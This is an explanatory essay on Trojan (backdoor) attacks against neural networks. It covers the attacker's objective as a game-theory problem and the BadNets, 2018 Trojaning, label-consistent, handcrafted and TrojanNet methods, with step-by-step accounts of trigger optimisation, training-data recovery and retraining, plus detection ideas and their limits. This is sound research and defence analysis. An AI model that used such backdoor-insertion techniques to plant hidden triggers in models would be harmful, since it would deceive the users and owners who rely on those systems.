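# Trojaning Attacks on Neural Networks and the Defender's Uncertainty About the Attacker's Objective

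## What is a Trojaned network, and what does it mean for an attacker to have an objective?

A Trojaned neural network is a machine-learning model with a hidden behaviour. On ordinary inputs it gives the answers its owner expects, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it does something an attacker chose in advance. Many researchers use "backdoored" to mean the same thing. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to Trojan programs on ordinary computers, which leave the infected machine working well while they send private information to someone else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds the condition that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise the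 model would misbehave often enough to make its users suspicious.

To find the best defence, a defender has to assume something about the attacker's objective. Given that assumption, the defender can compute a good defence using game theory, the mathematics of contests between players with their own aims. With Trojans, the assumption is unreliable because the attacker keeps the trigger and its effect secret.

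### How a network learns, and where an attacker gets in

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. It takes an input such as the pixels of a photograph, passes it through layers of simple units called neurons, and puts out a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is the network's answer. Engineers set the weights by training. They collect examples whose correct labels they know, and they choose a loss function, which is large when the network's probabilities are far from the correct label and small when they are close. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to bring the total loss down. If the examples are $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, with labels $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, and $F_w$ is the network with weights $w$, the aim is

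$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i} L\big(F_w(x_i), z_i\big).$$

Engineers usually can't find the exact minimum, so they accept weights with a low loss. They then measure accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training.

Training treats the labels as correct. If someone adds photographs of stop signs labeled "speed limit" to the training data, weights that reproduce the mistake have a lower loss than weights that correct it. Tampering with a model's data to corrupt it in training is called a poisoning attack.

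Attackers have an opportunity to insert a Trojan because few people build a network entirely by themselves. A user may take training data from a third party, rent computers for the training, or download a finished model. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes how a Trojan can enter by each of these routes. An attacker who controls the model itself does not have to touch the owner's data. NIST classifies this separately as model poisoning, and includes in that category the 2018 Trojaning attack, which starts from a network that somebody else has already trained.

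### Availability and integrity

Security engineers sort attacks by the property that they damage. In NIST's current terms, an availability breakdown keeps people from getting reliable service out of a system, and an integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs that the attacker wants. (NIST also has a category for privacy, which covers leaks of data and of model details.)

Some of the first poisoning attacks targeted availability. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email and let a spam filter learn from it. The filter then began to flag legitimate email as spam, which makes a filter useless if it happens often enough. The researchers did not care which legitimate messages it blocked.

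An attacker who cares about particular errors is attacking integrity. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, separates two kinds of integrity attack. In targeted poisoning, the attacker makes the model get specific, unaltered inputs wrong. In backdoor poisoning, the model gets any input wrong if it carries the trigger. Trojaning is an integrity attack that requires the attacker both to influence the model during training and to get the trigger into the input later. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature needs control of both.

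A defender can usually see availability poisoning in the standard performance figures, because it works by making them worse, whereas a Trojan can leave them almost unchanged.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what became the standard example in *BadNets*. They imagined a user who has an outside firm train a road-sign recogniser, and they played a dishonest firm. Their dataset had 8,612 images of American traffic signs, which the network had to sort into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each copied sign, and relabelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on the original and altered images together. They repeated the attack with a picture of a bomb in place of the square, and again with a flower.

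Four terms describe such an attack. The trigger is the yellow square. The target behaviour is what the network does when the trigger is present, in this case calling a stop sign a speed-limit sign. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network shows the target behaviour, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Gu and colleagues measured the following, in per cent:

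| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The averages are close, and the network with the flower trigger has a higher average than the honest one. On speed-limit signs, every Trojaned network does worse than the honest one, and the network with the bomb trigger does worse by 12 points. The user in this scenario has no honest network, so they can't make the class-by-class comparison that would give grounds for suspicion. They accept any network that reaches a target accuracy on a validation set. The attacker therefore has two aims, to pass that check and to get the chosen errors when the trigger appears. Since the validation set contains no stickers, passing the check gives no information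 about the second aim.

The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset, but not how often it would.

One set of weights can hold both behaviours. An attacker who could choose the network's structure could build two networks, one to read the sign and one to look for the sticker, and add a final layer that overrides the reading when the sticker is present. But the user fixes the structure in advance, so the attacker has to train a single network of that structure to do both jobs. In a closely related road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the sticker was in the picture. The rest of that layer behaved as before.

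### Writing the objective down

A game-theoretic treatment needs something more exact than "the attacker wants stop signs misread". Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, a master's thesis at McMaster University, takes over a formulation by Mei and Zhu from 2015 that treats poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$D_c \in \arg\max_{D_c \in \phi(D)} O_A(D_{val}, w') \quad \text{subject to} \quad w' \in \arg\min_{w} L(D_T \cup D_c,\, w).$$

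Here $D_T$ is the clean training data and $D_c$ is the set of poisoned points. In the inner problem, on the right, the owner trains as usual, finding weights $w'$ that minimise the loss on clean and poisoned data together, without knowing which is which. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the $D_c$ that would produce the weights scoring highest on $O_A$. $\phi(D)$ stands for the limits on what the attacker can inject.

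The attacker's objective, $O_A$, is a function that takes a trained network and returns a number, which the attacker wants to make as large as possible. "Objective" here does not mean a motive such as money or malice.

Ou notes that this problem is in general non-convex and NP-hard, so in practice attackers use approximations. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), for example, follows the training steps backwards to find out how a small change in a poisoned point would alter the final result. Gu and colleagues simply pasted stickers, changed labels and trained. The formula is therefore best read as a description of what a poisoner is trying to achieve, and attackers can score very well on it without solving it.

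The remaining symbol, $D_{val}$, is the set of inputs and labels on which the attacker evaluates the finished network. It need not look anything like the owner's validation set. Different kinds of attack differ mostly in what this set contains.

Suppose $O_A$ is the network's loss on ordinary road signs with their true labels. Maximising $O_A$ then means making the network perform as badly as possible, which is an availability attack. To produce chosen errors instead, Muñoz-González and colleagues keep the same inputs, replace the true labels with the ones the attacker wants, and put a minus sign in front of the loss. Maximising $O_A$ now means making the network good at giving the attacker's chosen answers. The review *Wild Patterns* (2017) presents error-specific poisoning in the same way. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the attacker can also leave some labels true to avoid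 disturbing the system's normal operation.

A Trojan needs only a change of inputs. Let the evaluation set have two parts: $D_{clean}$, ordinary signs with true labels, and $D_{trig}$, stop signs with the yellow square and the label "speed limit". The objective becomes

$$O_A = -L(D_{clean}, w') - L(D_{trig}, w').$$

The first term rewards the attacker for a network that passes inspection, and the second for one that produces the attacker's chosen output when the sticker is present. An attacker who cares more about one of these goals can give its term a larger weight.

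If the error rate stands in for the loss, the road-sign experiment gives very different results for the same network with the same weights, depending on the choice of evaluation set. On ordinary signs with true labels, the yellow-square attack was weak, raising the average error from 10.0% to 10.7%. On stop signs with the square and the label "speed limit", it succeeded nine times out of ten.

A defender who learned what the trigger looked like would still have to find out what the attacker wanted it to make the network do. Gu and colleagues ran a second attack with the same yellow square, this time training the network to give any wrong label, picked at random. That network classified only 1.3% of the signs with the square correctly. A network without the Trojan classified 82.0% of such signs correctly, so the square alone did little damage. With handwritten digits, there are 90 ways to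 pick a digit and a different digit for the network to mistake it for, and the team made a working Trojan for each.

### Matching pennies

The other half of the background is game theory, and a children's game is enough to introduce it. Two players, Even and Odd, each put down a penny at the same moment. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd. If they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even. Even's winnings are:

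| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even plays tails | −1 | +1 |

Odd's winnings are the same numbers with the signs reversed. A two-player game in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss is a zero-sum game.

No fixed choice is safe. If Even always plays heads, Odd will notice and play tails. After any round, the loser would rather have played the other side. So Even does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Even plays heads with probability $p$. Even wins on average $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ when Odd plays heads, and $1 - 2p$ when Odd plays tails. With $p = 0.7$, these averages are $+0.4$ and $-0.4$. If Odd works this out, Odd will play tails every time, and Even will lose an average of 0.4 of a penny a round.

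In general, Even's worst case is a loss of $|2p - 1|$, which is zero only at $p = 0.5$. A strategy with the smallest worst-case loss is a minimax strategy, and for both Even and Odd that means tossing the coin. When both toss, a player who switches to any other strategy still averages zero, so neither gains by deviating alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

The cautious strategies form an equilibrium here, as they do in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In such games, any two minimax strategies, one for each player, form a Nash equilibrium, and all equilibria have the same payoffs. Ou states that equilibria always have identical payoffs without restricting the claim to zero-sum games, which is wrong. For example, suppose two friends who have lost touch in a town want to find each other. Meeting at the café is worth 2 to each of them,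 meeting at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. Both going to the café is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the station, but the café is worth twice as much. In a game that is not zero-sum, a player therefore can't work out what the game is worth just by finding an equilibrium.

So far both players have moved at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees that commitment before responding. If Even has to show the penny first, Odd wins every round. If Even only has to announce the probabilities, and Odd sees those but not the coin, Even can announce a fair toss and still average zero.

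The pennies game becomes a poisoning game if the attacker chooses between sets of poisoned points and the defender chooses between ways of protecting the training, such as stricter or looser settings of a sanitisation filter, which removes suspicious points before training starts. Each cell of the table then holds the value of $O_A$ for the resulting network. Ou makes the game zero-sum by having the defender try to minimise the same function that the attacker tries to maximise.

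Solving such a game requires knowing the payoffs in the table. Suppose that in matching pennies, Odd paid Even 3 pennies instead of 1 for a match on heads. Even's best probability of playing heads would drop from a half to a third, which would guarantee Even an average win of at least a third of a penny per round. If Even didn't know about the change, Even would keep tossing a fair coin, and an opponent who always played tails would hold Even's average winnings to zero.

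A defender can fill in the table reasonably well for an availability attack, because the attacker's evaluation set resembles the defender's own test data and both sides can measure the loss of accuracy. For a Trojan, the table depends on $D_{trig}$, which contains inputs with a trigger the defender has never seen and labels only the attacker knows. A zero-sum analysis requires $O_A$, which is secret here. Ou gives Trojaning as the example of a case where the defender would have to approximate $O_A$, and where the game may no longer be zero-sum.

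## How does the 2018 Trojaning attack work?

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that an attacker can insert a Trojan into a published model with little more than its weights. They assumed the attacker can read and change every weight, but has none of the training or test data and had no influence on the original training. Gu and colleagues' dishonest firm, by contrast, held the training data and ran the training. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither the data nor control of the training, because many publishers release only the trained weights and keep the data private. The attacker downloads the model, alters it and publishes the altered copy for others to use.

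Reusing other people's models was already common. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that in 2016 more than 13.7% of the deep-learning projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, reused at least one such model.

The main example in the 2018 paper is VGG-Face, a public 38-layer network that identifies the person in a photograph from among 2,622 people. Given a photograph of anyone else, it picks one of the 2,622 with low confidence. Liu and colleagues altered the network so that it identifies any face with a small semi-transparent stamp as the actor A.J. Buckley, but identifies faces without the stamp as it did before.

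In the notation of the previous section, $D_{clean}$ contains ordinary photographs of the 2,622 people with their true names, and $D_{trig}$ contains stamped faces labeled "A.J. Buckley". The attacker has no photographs for $D_{clean}$ but can choose a stamp to suit the network. Gu and colleagues chose a yellow square and then trained a network to respond to it, whereas Liu and colleagues started with the network and looked for a stamp that would make it respond strongly.

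### Computing the trigger

The attacker fixes the outline and position of the trigger, for example the shape of the Apple logo, and leaves its colours open. The attack program picks a neuron in one of the network's internal layers and adjusts the pixels inside the outline to make that neuron's value as high as possible. As in training, the program makes many small adjustments, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. If $f_n(x)$ is the value of neuron $n$ for the image $x$, and $v$ is a high target value, the program looks for

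$$\min_{x}\, \big(v - f_n(x)\big)^2, \qquad x = 0 \text{ outside the outline}.$$

In one example, a plain logo gave the neuron a value of 0.1. The program aimed for 100 and reached 10, which was enough.

A strong response lets the attacker raise the target's score when the trigger is present while barely changing the scores of ordinary faces. Liu and colleagues illustrate the later retraining with a link from the neuron to the target name, whose weight grows from 0.5 to 1. If the link is direct, the neuron adds its value times this weight to the name's score. With the trigger present, the neuron's value is 10, so its contribution rises from 5 to 10. On an ordinary face, where the value might be 0.1, the contribution rises only from 0.05 to 0.1. If the attacker had instead used an ordinary logo that raised the neuron's value only to 0.2, the weight would have to grow by 25 to add the same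 5 points, and each ordinary face would then add 2.5 points to A.J. Buckley's score. According to Liu and colleagues, an arbitrary logo tends to have a small effect on most neurons, so amplifying that effect disturbs the network's normal answers.

Some neurons barely respond whatever the pixels are. Liu and colleagues found that these neurons have weak connections to the neighbouring layers. They therefore chose the neuron with the largest total weight, ignoring signs, on its links from the layer before:

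$$n = \arg\max_{t} \sum_{j} |W_{j,t}|.$$

The 2018 paper compared a neuron chosen by this rule with one chosen at random. The trigger raised the first neuron's value from 0 to 107 and left the second at 0. With the first neuron, the finished attack succeeded on 91.6% of stamped photographs of people the network was trained to recognize, and clean accuracy was 71.7%. With the second, the figures were 47.4% and 57.3%. The comparison shows that a bad choice of neuron can weaken the attack, but it included only one random neuron, so it doesn't show how often a random choice would be bad.

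Even with the unresponsive neuron, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of stamped photographs of strangers. Strangers are probably an easy test, because the clean network has no confident answer for the stamp to override. The success rate on people the network was trained to recognize is therefore more informative.

### Recovering substitutes for the training data

A network retrained only on stamped faces could lose its ability to name ordinary ones, so the attacker also needs examples of the network's normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues recovered these from the network itself. For each of the 2,622 names, they started with an average face, blended from a public collection of photographs, and adjusted its pixels until the network gave that name with a confidence close to 1.

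Most of the resulting images look nothing like the person. They reflect what the network associates with each name, and they worked well enough to replace photographs in retraining.

Images made in this way have sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a network could learn to rely on that noise. Liu and colleagues therefore smoothed each image $x$ as they went along, replacing it with the image $y$ that minimises

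$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n} (x_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda V(y).$$

The first term keeps $y$ close to $x$, $V(y)$ measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In one test, the Trojaned network had a clean accuracy of 71.4% with smoothing and 69.7% without it, while the attack success rate hardly changed.

The attacker uses the recovered images in place of $D_{clean}$ in their objective, so they, too, have to approximate part of $O_A$. They know the trigger and the target name exactly, but can only estimate how the altered network will perform on real photographs. Liu and colleagues had the real photographs and used them to check the results.

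### Retraining the later layers

The retraining data includes each recovered image twice, once unchanged and labeled with its own name, and once with the trigger added and labeled A.J. Buckley. Retraining starts from the published weights and changes only the layers after the chosen neuron, which saves much time. Because the earlier layers stay the same, the trigger excites the neuron exactly as strongly as it did when the program computed the trigger.

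Retraining strengthens the path from the neuron to the target name. It also weakens other links to that name, because otherwise the model would start assigning it to ordinary faces too.

Liu and colleagues got their best results from neurons in the middle layers. In the early layers of an image network, each neuron receives information from only a small part of the picture, so most of the trigger doesn't affect it. A neuron in one of the last layers has few weights after it for the attacker to retrain.

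### Designs that failed

Liu and colleagues also described several designs that did not work. These failures are the best evidence for the parts of the final one.

The researchers first tried the attack without the recovered images, using an incremental learning method to train the face network on stamped photographs of strangers. Such methods teach a network something new without its old training data, mostly by keeping changes to the weights small. The attack succeeded on 99% of stamped strangers but only 36% of stamped photographs of people the network already knew, because the small changes did not outweigh what it had learned about their faces. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points to 73.5%.

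In another attempt, Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had obtained a small part of the training data. They retrained the network on larger and larger portions of it, recorded how the weights changed, and extrapolated to the weights they would have got from the full dataset. Of the three kinds of curve they tried, the exponential gave a clean accuracy of 64% and a success rate of 68%, and the quadratic gave 1% on both. The straight line gave 80% on one measure and 39% on the other, but the two figures are swapped between the paper's text and its table, so it is unclear which is which.

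"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" also tests a version in which the attacker can choose any picture as the trigger. The attacker finds neurons whose values change when the picture is added to a face, and increases the weights from those neurons to the target name. Clean accuracy was 65% and the success rate was 64%. Many neurons responded slightly to the picture, and none responded much more than the rest.

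Finally, they skipped the internal neuron and computed a trigger that directly excited the output for the target name. On an otherwise empty image, this trigger brought the output to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1. On faces it mostly failed:

| Trigger computed for | Clean accuracy | Success on known people | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal neuron | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Output neuron | 78.0% | 18.7% | 39.7% |

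Liu and colleagues gave two reasons for designing the trigger to excite an internal neuron rather than the output neuron for the target name. In the original network, the pixels in the trigger's area only weakly influence that output neuron. There are also no layers after the output neuron for the attacker to retrain. A trigger for an internal neuron only has to excite that neuron, because retraining then builds the connection to the name.

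A Trojan does not always need a computed trigger. Gu and colleagues' arbitrary yellow square worked well, although they had the real training data. Pang and colleagues compared eight attacks on a common platform and found that a one-pixel trigger often suffices, with a success rate above 95%. They also found that training a Trojaned model from scratch often works better than altering an honest one. Their attacker has a training set, however, and the 2018 design is best understood as a way to manage without one. Their results do support its idea of fitting the trigger to the network, since they got stronger and less conspicuous attacks by optimising the trigger and the model together.

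The attack has since become a standard point of comparison, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of attacks and defences for testing, includes it. Some newer attacks need even less data and retraining. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) reports a 99.2% success rate from directly editing the weights of a small handwritten-digit network, with no data or retraining.

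### Results in five applications

Besides face recognition, Liu and colleagues attacked networks that recognise spoken words, estimate a person's age from a photograph, judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and steer a simulated car. The table gives their main results, in per cent, for all of these except the driving network. "Original data" means the dataset that came with each model, and "outside data" means similar data from other sources.

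| Application | Clean accuracy after the attack | Drop, in points | Success rate, original data | Success rate, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 75.4 | 2.6 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Speech recognition | 96 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Age recognition | 55.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentence attitude | 75.5 | 3.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

The paper's text describes the clean-accuracy column as the accuracy of the original models, but its other tables show that the figures are for the Trojaned models. The original face network, for example, scored 78.0%.

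The driving network outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 instead of a class label, so the attack's effect was measured by steering error rather than success rate. The trigger was a roadside billboard with a particular picture, and Liu and colleagues retrained the network to steer slightly right when the billboard was in view. The steering error stayed at 0.018 on roads without the billboard, the same as before the attack. It rose to 0.393 on roads with the billboard, and in the demonstration the car left the road.

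The sentence results overstate the attack's success because they count any triggered sentence that the network classifies as positive, including sentences that were positive to begin with. If half of the sentences are positive, a reasonably accurate network without the trojan would already score about 50%. The trigger was a fixed sequence of words starting at the 25th word of the input. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported success rates of 75.3% for a one-word trigger, 76.6% for three words and 90.8% for five.

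That version also reports a looser accuracy measure for the age network, which sorts faces into eight age ranges. This measure, which researchers often use, counts an answer in a neighbouring range as correct. The attack lowered exact accuracy by only 0.2 points but lowered the looser accuracy by 8.5 points, to 80.6%. More of the Trojaned network's mistakes were therefore off by more than one age range, which a user who checked only exact accuracy would have missed.

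The trigger's shape and size strongly affected the attack on the face network. The main result comes from the logo, the best of three shapes. A square succeeded 86.8% of the time, and a watermark spread across the whole picture succeeded 59.1% of the time. Some layers of this network pass on only the highest value in each region, and a thinly spread pattern is less likely to supply it. A trigger covering 4% of the image lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 points and succeeded 71.5% of the time, whereas one covering 10% didn't lower clean accuracy and always succeeded. Making the trigger less visible therefore weakens the attack.

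Transparency had a similar effect. The success rate was 98.8% for an opaque square, 86.8% at 30% transparency and 36.2% at 70%. The summary of the main results lists the logo as 70% transparent, which fits badly with these numbers. Liu and colleagues say they varied only the shape when they compared the logo with the square, and the square's results in that comparison almost exactly match those at 30% transparency. The logo was therefore probably 30% transparent too.

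The attack on the face network took more than three and a half days, although the paper claims that the attack can Trojan a very complex model within a day. The paper's table gives 12.7 minutes for computing the trigger, 5,000 minutes for recovering the training data, which required making an image for each of the 2,622 names, and 218 minutes for retraining. Liu and colleagues say "several days" in their conference slides. The other four attacks took between about two and seven hours. All of this ran on a laptop without a graphics processor, so the longer time does little to make the attack less practical.

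### Would a user notice?

In the 2018 attack, the attacker started from a clean public network, so a user who knew which one could compare it with the trojaned copy. The user in Gu and colleagues' attack had no clean network for comparison.

An attacker therefore has a reason to offer a model that looks like an improvement. Liu and colleagues tried this by including in the retraining data the public dataset they later used for evaluation. The face network's accuracy rose to 79.6%, which is 1.6 points above the honest network, and the age network's rose by 7.9 points. They acknowledged that the networks had improved on that dataset and not necessarily on new inputs. The attack's success rate on known faces also fell from 95.5% to 67.2%. The two terms of $O_A$ conflicted, and an attacker who wants users to adopt the model may accept a lower success rate in exchange for higher measured accuracy.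 Liu and colleagues did not upload these models to the model-sharing site they had in mind.

The 2018 team released some of its Trojaned face networks for research. Another team tested two of them for *ConFoc* (2020), a proposed defence. The networks' accuracy on clean images was so low that the second team used only the people whom they seldom misidentified. At least on this dataset, much of this inaccuracy was already present before the network was Trojaned.

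Users may also change a model after downloading it. In transfer learning, a user keeps most of a network and retrains its last layers for a new task. Liu and colleagues turned their Trojaned age network into one that recognises gender by retraining its last two layers, and did the same with an honest age network:

| Gender network made from | Accuracy on ordinary faces | Accuracy on faces with the trigger |
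|---|---|---|
| Honest age network | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Trojaned age network | 76.2% | 56.0% |

The network made from the honest one still classified 74.8% of the triggered faces correctly, so the trigger alone did little harm. The Trojan caused the drop to 56.0% accuracy, which is not far above guessing between two possible answers. The attacker's chosen age range was no longer a possible output, so Liu and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. The attacker could still cause errors on demand but could no longer control which errors occurred, so the labels in $D_{trig}$ no longer described what the attack could achieve. The user in this single experiment replaced only the last two layers, and more extensive retraining might have removed more of the Trojan.

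Liu and colleagues also tested two filters from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool an unaltered network. One reduces the number of colours in the image. At its strongest setting, it cut the face network's clean accuracy from 71.75% to 30.4% and raised the attack success rate from 83.65% to 96.65%.

The other filter blurs the image. To discourage users from applying it, Liu and colleagues first retrained the network on blurred faces with wrong labels, so that blurring would also hurt its normal performance. The strongest blurring still lowered the attack's success rate on known people much more than it lowered clean accuracy. The success rate fell 34 points, from 86.2% to 52.1%, while clean accuracy fell 9 points, from 68.95% to 59.9%. These figures do not support Liu and colleagues' claim that the two fell by similar amounts. Blurring did not stop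 the attack, which still succeeded 98% of the time on strangers.

### Looking for one label that dominates the errors

Liu and colleagues ended by suggesting a way to detect their attack. Because a Trojaned network has learned to favour the target label, they proposed counting how often each label appears among the network's wrong answers. The clean face network's mistakes were spread almost evenly across the labels, while label 14, the target, stood out clearly among the Trojaned network's mistakes. They wrote that their other Trojaned models showed similar patterns, but published no figures for them.

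The paper does not specify whether the test inputs included faces with the trigger. If they did, the peak is expected, and a defender who lacks the trigger could not repeat the test. If they did not, the test depends on the Trojan also changing the model's answers to inputs without the trigger.

With thousands of labels, even a small leak would be visible. The face network gave wrong answers 22.0% of the time before the attack and 24.6% afterwards. If all the additional mistakes went to the target label, it would receive about a tenth of all mistakes, compared with an even share of about one in 2,600. A leak would be harder to see in the age network, which has eight labels, was already wrong 44% of the time, and became wrong only 0.2 points more often. The additional mistakes alone would not produce a noticeable peak, although the Trojan might also redirect mistakes the network already made.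 The attacker has good reason to reduce the leak, and retraining on the recovered images does so.

A defender who counts labels also assumes that the attacker has a single target label, shared by every input in $D_{trig}$, without knowing what those inputs are. This guess about the attacker's objective is wrong for some attackers. Gu and colleagues trained a network to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square appeared, so the triggered mistakes had no common target. Liu and colleagues' driving network has no labels to count. After transfer learning, their age network no longer had the target label, yet the trigger still caused mistakes.

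Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, point out that an attacker could also infect several labels, or make the trigger work only on certain classes of input. They tried the error count on their own Trojaned networks, and it consistently failed on one, a traffic-sign recogniser. Their definition of a backdoor ties each trigger to one target label, so the test can fail even when the defender guesses the objective correctly. They suggest this happens because a Trojan can affect a network's outputs on ordinary inputs in unexpected ways, which may differ between networks. Liu later took another approach in his doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, which describes a detector that stimulates individual neurons inside a network, measures how the outputs change, and then tries to reconstruct a trigger.

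## How else can a backdoor be inserted, and how do the attackers' goals differ?

The 2018 attack modifies a trained network by retraining it. Some other attackers only add examples to someone else's training data. Others set weights by hand, attach extra neurons, or publish a model whose backdoor starts working after the victim retrains it. These methods require different kinds of access and leave the defender with different things to inspect. A defender who knows the method may still know little about the attacker's goal.

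### Poisoned data with correct labels

The dishonest firm in Gu and colleagues' scenario ran the training itself, so nobody else saw the stop signs labeled "speed limit". An attacker who can only contribute examples has to expect the owner to look through them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how well mislabeled images would survive such a check. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images split evenly among ten classes such as birds, frogs and airplanes. Gu and colleagues had reported that their attack worked when a tenth of the training images carried the trigger, but Turner and colleagues needed only 75 images.

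The poisoned images were easy to find, though. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set by loss. About 20 of the set's 100 poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, and anyone looking at those 20 could see that the labels were wrong.

An attacker could put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that every label is correct, but this mostly fails. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class's images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

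Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In the more effective of their two versions, they took an image $x$ with its true label $y$ and used a separate network, with weights $\theta$, to look for a similar image with a high loss:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird. For a network trained on such images, the bird is hard to learn from and the trigger is easier. When Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the network's loss on them was high throughout training, which supports this explanation. With 75 poisoned images, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes, and clean accuracy didn't noticeably change.

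This attacker needs some knowledge of the victim's network and training procedure, and access to similar data. The attack was weaker but still worked when the attacker knew less. The defender has the entire poisoned dataset, and every label in it looks right. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes later attacks that also keep the labels correct but target several labels at once.

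### Editing weights and adding neurons

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) describe an attacker who supplies the model and inserts the backdoor by changing its weights directly, without poisoning any data. The attack success rate was above 96% across four datasets and four network architectures. An attacker who poisons data has to accept the weights that training produces, but this attacker can choose them, which Hong and colleagues used to evade many defences. The defender receives a network with the expected structure and has no poisoned dataset to search.

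If the attacker can change the structure as well, they can build the separate trigger detector that Gu and colleagues' attacker had to do without. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a module of 32 neurons called TrojanNet. It looks at a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and recognises 4,368 patterns, each of which the attacker can assign to a label. For anything else, it outputs zeros. A final layer combines its output with that of the original network:

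$$y = \alpha\, y_{trojan} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{original}.$$

Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7. When one of the patterns is present, the module gives its label a score of 1, which contributes 0.7 to the total. The original network can contribute at most 0.3 to any other label, so the module's label wins. Without a pattern, the module contributes nothing and the original network's favourite label stays on top. (A further step rescales the scores so that they still look like ordinary probabilities.)

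The attacker needs no training data and leaves the original weights alone, but must be able to add neurons and connections before the victim gets the model. Tang and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, giving each class its own trigger. Every trigger worked every time, and clean accuracy fell 0.1 points from 93.7%. They write that there was no loss on any of their four main tasks, but their table shows this small loss on two of them.

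Tang and colleagues used the BadNets method to infect several labels of a traffic-sign network. The attack's success rate fell from 97.4% with one infected label to 52.3% with eight. They suggest the method needs too much poisoned data, since they used a fifth of the training set for each label. If they kept to that proportion, the poisoned images for eight labels would have outnumbered the clean ones. Turner and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned images for one label, so the large proportion may partly explain the drop.

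TrojanNet has 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, a common image network, so the increase in model size would not make a user suspicious. A user who specified the model's structure in advance could still find the extra neurons by comparing it with the specification.

### A backdoor that the victim completes

Liu and colleagues' age network could still cause errors after a user had turned it into a gender network, but the attacker could no longer choose which ones. Gu and colleagues had found something similar with road signs. They retrained the last layers of a Trojaned American sign network to recognise five kinds of Swedish signs, and did the same with an honest network:

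| Swedish network made from | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Trojaned American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Trojaned network with strengthened neurons | 68.3% | 45.1% |

For the last row, they took the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before retraining. The paper reports that this lowered clean accuracy by 3%, but its own table shows a drop of 4.4 points compared with the network made from the clean one.

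In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) found a way for an attacker to keep control of the target when the network is retrained. Suppose an attacker wants a company's face-recognition system to mistake anyone with a certain mark for one particular employee. The company will build its system by retraining a public network that recognises celebrities. That network has no label for the employee that the attacker could connect the trigger to.

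Yao and colleagues connected it to an internal layer instead. They trained the public network so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same values in that layer as real photographs of the employee do. If $F^{K}_w(x)$ stands for the values in layer $K$, $\phi$ for the values typical of the employee, and $x_\Delta$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, the training minimises

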